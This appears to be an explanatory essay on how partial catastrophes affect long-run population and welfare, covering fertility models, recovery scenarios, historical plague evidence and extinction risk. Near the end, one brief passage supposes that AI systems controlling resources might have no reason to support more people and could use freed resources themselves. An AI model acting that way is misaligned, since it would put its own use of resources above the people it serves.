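Each generation lasts 25 years. Capital earns a third of income, productivity stays constant, and the population would stay constant without a catastrophe. Raising a child takes some goods and 16 percent of a parent's working time.

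### When higher wages mean fewer children

Recovery is uncertain because raising children takes time. If half the population dies and all capital survives, wages rise by 26 percent, so an hour spent with a child costs 26 percent more in lost pay. This discourages people from having children, which economists call the substitution effect. But parents are also richer and can afford more children, which is the income effect.

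In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the income effect is stronger if fewer than about 13 percent of people die, and the population makes up part of the loss. Above 13 percent, the substitution effect is stronger, and the population ends up proportionally smaller than it was just after the deaths. The ratio of the share of future lives lost to the share of people killed is highest for a catastrophe that kills roughly 35 percent. It must fall for larger catastrophes, because one that kills 90 percent, for example, can't remove more than 100 percent of future lives.

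These thresholds come from a model with standard parameters, chosen for an economy with ordinary births and deaths, so they don't estimate what would happen after a real catastrophe. The model also leaves out grief, disrupted medicine and any shortage of partners. Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that preventing some partial losses could do more good per dollar than preventing extinction.

Still, the mechanism matters for comparing the objectives, because the survivors' gain partly causes the further loss. The total includes both the higher wages and the loss of the children who are never born because of them, while the snapshot average includes only the wages.

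Full automation would probably weaken this effect. In Restrepo's model, deaths don't raise wages, so a parent's time doesn't become more expensive. Survivors who inherit machines become richer, and with only this income effect left, they should have more children. Survivors who own no machines would have no economic reason to change how many children they have.

The Black Death may have discouraged births in the way the Barro–Becker model describes. Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *How the West "Invented" Fertility Restriction*, argue that the plague left so much land per person that English farmers switched from grain to livestock, which employed more women. Most of these women were live-in servants who lost their jobs if they married or became pregnant, so they married later and had fewer children. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that without livestock farming, women in early modern England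 would have married more than four years earlier. In their account, lower fertility kept output per person from falling back to its pre-plague level.

Edwards and Ogilvie reject this explanation in *Did the Black Death Cause Economic Development by "Inventing" Fertility Restriction?* They find that women didn't have to stay unmarried to do livestock work, and point out that historians disagree about whether late marriage even began after the plague. England's population eventually recovered and real wages fell, as Malthus's theory predicts, but the recovery started only after a century of low population.

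### When the catastrophe destroys capital too

Alexandrie and Eden consider a nuclear war that kills half the population and destroys half the capital. Wages and wealth per person stay the same, so parents in the Barro–Becker model would have no reason to change how many children they have. Alexandrie and Eden conclude that the population would stay 50 percent below its old path permanently, and that the long-term value ratio would be exactly 1.

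This result doesn't depend on the calibration. It requires only that halving the people and the capital halves output, and that parents respond to their own income and not to population size. The first condition is doubtful over long periods, because fewer people produce fewer ideas. Alexandrie and Eden mention this effect but leave it out.

Recovery also depends on whether the catastrophe destroys land. In a summary of the chapter, Alexandrie explains that none of the three models predicts a recovery if natural resources shrink in the same proportion as people and capital. If a war spares the land, the Malthusian model still predicts a recovery. A pandemic and a war with the same death toll could therefore have very different effects on the number of people who ever live.

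### Half the population dies

To see how much recovery matters, suppose half of an otherwise constant population dies. The population then either grows back over 100 years, at about 0.7 percent a year, or never recovers. Land is fixed and earns a third of income, so survivors consume 26 percent more at first, and some gain lasts as long as the population stays smaller. Utility from consumption c is 7 − 1/c, and there is no discounting.

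| What happens | Years counted | Average objective | Total objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery in 100 years | 100 | +1.8% | −27% |
| No recovery | 100 | +3.4% | −48% |
| Full recovery in 100 years | 10,000 | +0.02% | −0.3% |
| No recovery | 10,000 | +3.4% | −48% |
| Extinction | Either | −100% | −100% |

In a world of eight billion people, the catastrophe removes about 220 billion years of life if the population recovers, however long humanity lasts. If the population does not recover, the loss is 400 billion years of life in the first century and 40 trillion over 10,000 years. Recovery therefore prevents a little under half of the loss in total welfare over a century, and almost all of it over 10,000 years.

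Under the total objective, extinction is only about twice as bad as permanently losing half the population, but more than 300 times as bad over 10,000 years if the population recovers from that loss.

Recovery makes less difference to a planner who discounts future welfare. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, with no end date, total welfare falls by 35 percent with recovery and 48 percent without. The earlier calculations of acceptable risk assumed no recovery. In Jones's model with γ at 2, a recovery within 100 years would raise the highest acceptable risk of losing half the population from 9.8 to about 16 percent.

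### Why recovery lowers the average

In the table, recovery is better under the total objective and worse under the average one. Each birth during the recovery adds a life to the total but leaves less land for everyone else, so the snapshot average falls back toward its old level. A planner who maximized that average would prefer the population to stay small, and might even spend money to keep it that way.

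With ordinary capital instead of land, recovery can push the average below what it would have been without the catastrophe, because the new workers need capital too. In the Solow model, at the saving and depreciation rates used earlier, the survivors' gain disappears after about 37 years if the population grows back over a century, and output per person is 4 percent below its old path by the end of the recovery. Under the average objective, the deaths would count as a benefit and the later births as a harm.

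The next table shows the results for each account of fertility when a large share of the population dies. It still leaves out any effect on ideas.

| Case | Long-run population | Snapshot average |
|---|---|---|
| Capital survives, land limits numbers | Recovers | Rises, then returns to its old path |
| Capital survives, fixed family norms | Lower by the share killed | Rises, and stays higher only if land is scarce |
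| Capital survives, Barro–Becker | Lower by more than the share killed | Rises, then returns to its old path |
| Capital falls by the same share, Barro–Becker | Lower by the share killed | Doesn't change |

In the last row, half of humanity could die without changing the snapshot average in any later year. The lifetime average would fall in all four cases because of the early deaths.

### How long the fertility rules would hold

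The loss is permanent only if parents follow the same rules for as long as humanity exists. Alexandrie and Eden show how much depends on this assumption with a deliberately extreme calculation. They combine a charity that distributes malaria nets, at $5,000 per life saved, with $40,000 of new capital for each person saved. The added capital keeps the ratio of capital to people the same, so in the Barro–Becker model each life saved raises the population by the same proportion forever.

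At $45,000 per life, $100 buys 0.0022 of a life. If humanity can expect 10²⁴ future people, that fraction eventually leads to 275 billion additional lives, about a thousand times an existing estimate for $100 spent on pandemic protection. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the number literally. It is better evidence that no fertility model can be trusted over such long periods than that malaria nets are the best investment in the far future.

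Evolution is one reason to expect the rules to change. In an online discussion of Alexandrie and Eden's paper, a reader argued that genes and cultures that favor large families would spread over hundreds of generations until resources became scarce again. Alexandrie replied that fertility in such groups has tended to fall toward or below replacement, the level that keeps a population constant. He added that if humanity faces a 1 percent risk of extinction each century, it has a 0.004 percent chance of lasting 100,000 years.

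That reply works only if selection is very slow. At the same extinction risk, humanity would have a 61 percent chance of lasting another 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and about the same share of the expected future would come after that. Even a recovery that slow would therefore prevent most of the loss under an undiscounted total. The evidence about high-fertility groups is a better answer, although it covers only a few generations.

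Over shorter periods, a lasting loss looks more likely. *Population After a Catastrophe*, by a researcher at CEARCH, a group that studies possible priorities for charity, considers a disaster that leaves one billion people alive. If women had four surviving children each, the population could return to eight billion in three generations. At the growth rates from 1000 to 1500, recovery would take about 2,000 years.

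The CEARCH report predicts that the population would grow for a while after the disaster and then peak well below its old level. Someone who had planned to have one or two children would probably not want five afterwards, and survivors with books and working machines would pass through the high-growth stage of development faster than people did after 1800. The prediction is a reasoned guess, not a forecast from a model, but it fits the low birth rates of rich countries with plenty of land, such as Canada and Australia.

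Even without a catastrophe, the population might not stay constant. Spears and Geruso (2023) point out in *With a Whimper* that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would cause a rapid decline. The published version of their chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism*, describes a fall to a few hundred million people over a few centuries. At Canada's rate of about 1.5 children per woman, eight billion people would become fewer than 300 million in ten generations. If a catastrophe first killed half of the eight billion, the population would reach that level about two generations sooner.

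The long-run loss from the catastrophe depends on how the population decline ends. If it ends because norms change at a certain date, the population will be half as large from then on as it would have been without the catastrophe. If it ends only when there are too few people to run an industrial economy, and birth rates rise again, the catastrophe mainly makes this happen two generations earlier.

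### What AI could change

Alexandrie and Eden think artificial intelligence might bring back the conditions Malthus described. Machine labor and capital could grow rapidly for a long time, until energy or land limited further growth. In that case, a catastrophe that killed part of the population would reduce its size only temporarily, and preventing extinction would again do more good per dollar than preventing smaller catastrophes.

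But resource limits restore the human population only if people get the resources that the deaths free up. If machines compete for the same land and energy, their owners may find it more profitable to build data centers than to support larger families. If AI systems controlled the resources, they might have no reason to support more people. The limit would then apply to people and machines together, and additional machines could use the freed resources instead of additional people.

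New ways of having children could also make present-day fertility models useless. Alexandrie and Eden mention cloning, choosing the sex of children and copying minds into computers. The CEARCH report says artificial wombs are unlikely to help much, because pregnancy is a small part of the cost of raising a child. Digital people, if they are possible, would matter far more, since their number would depend mainly on energy and computing power. The total would then depend more on whether a growth model counts them in N, and with what utility, than on any assumption about human births.

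A catastrophe could make such technology harder to develop by killing the people who would have worked on it, though that depends on what survives. A reader commenting on *Population After a Catastrophe* suggests that after some AI disasters, there might be more industry than before even with 90 percent of people dead.

### Extinction after a collapse

A smaller population may also be more likely to die out. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, finds that failed harvests and natural shocks seriously threaten survivors once they number in the tens of thousands or fewer. Parfit's hypothetical war, which kills 99 percent of people, would leave 80 million, about a thousand times as many. Only a catastrophe that killed around 99.999 percent of people would immediately bring the population close to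 the dangerous level.

The slower danger is that a small population would be more vulnerable to extinction for centuries. Spears and Geruso argue, in discussing falling birth rates, that a threat a large population could withstand might wipe out a small one. If a catastrophe permanently raised the risk of extinction from 1 to 2 percent a century, humanity's expected future would shrink from 10,000 to 5,000 years. Without discounting, total welfare would fall as much as if the population had permanently halved, even if everyone who died had been replaced.

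The average objective also counts this added risk, which would halve the time for which people can enjoy the average. A 3 percent gain for survivors would not nearly make up for that. At a discount rate of 3 percent, however, the added risk lowers either score by only about 0.3 percent, so under the average the survivors' gain would still exceed the loss.

A small population can therefore have high average welfare until shortly before it disappears. Stevenson (2024), in *The Dangerous Allure of Low Fertility*, simulates a simple foraging society with human lifespans and finds that lower fertility makes each person wealthier. Rising wealth encourages the society to have still fewer children, until chance fluctuations in births and deaths become increasingly likely to wipe it out.
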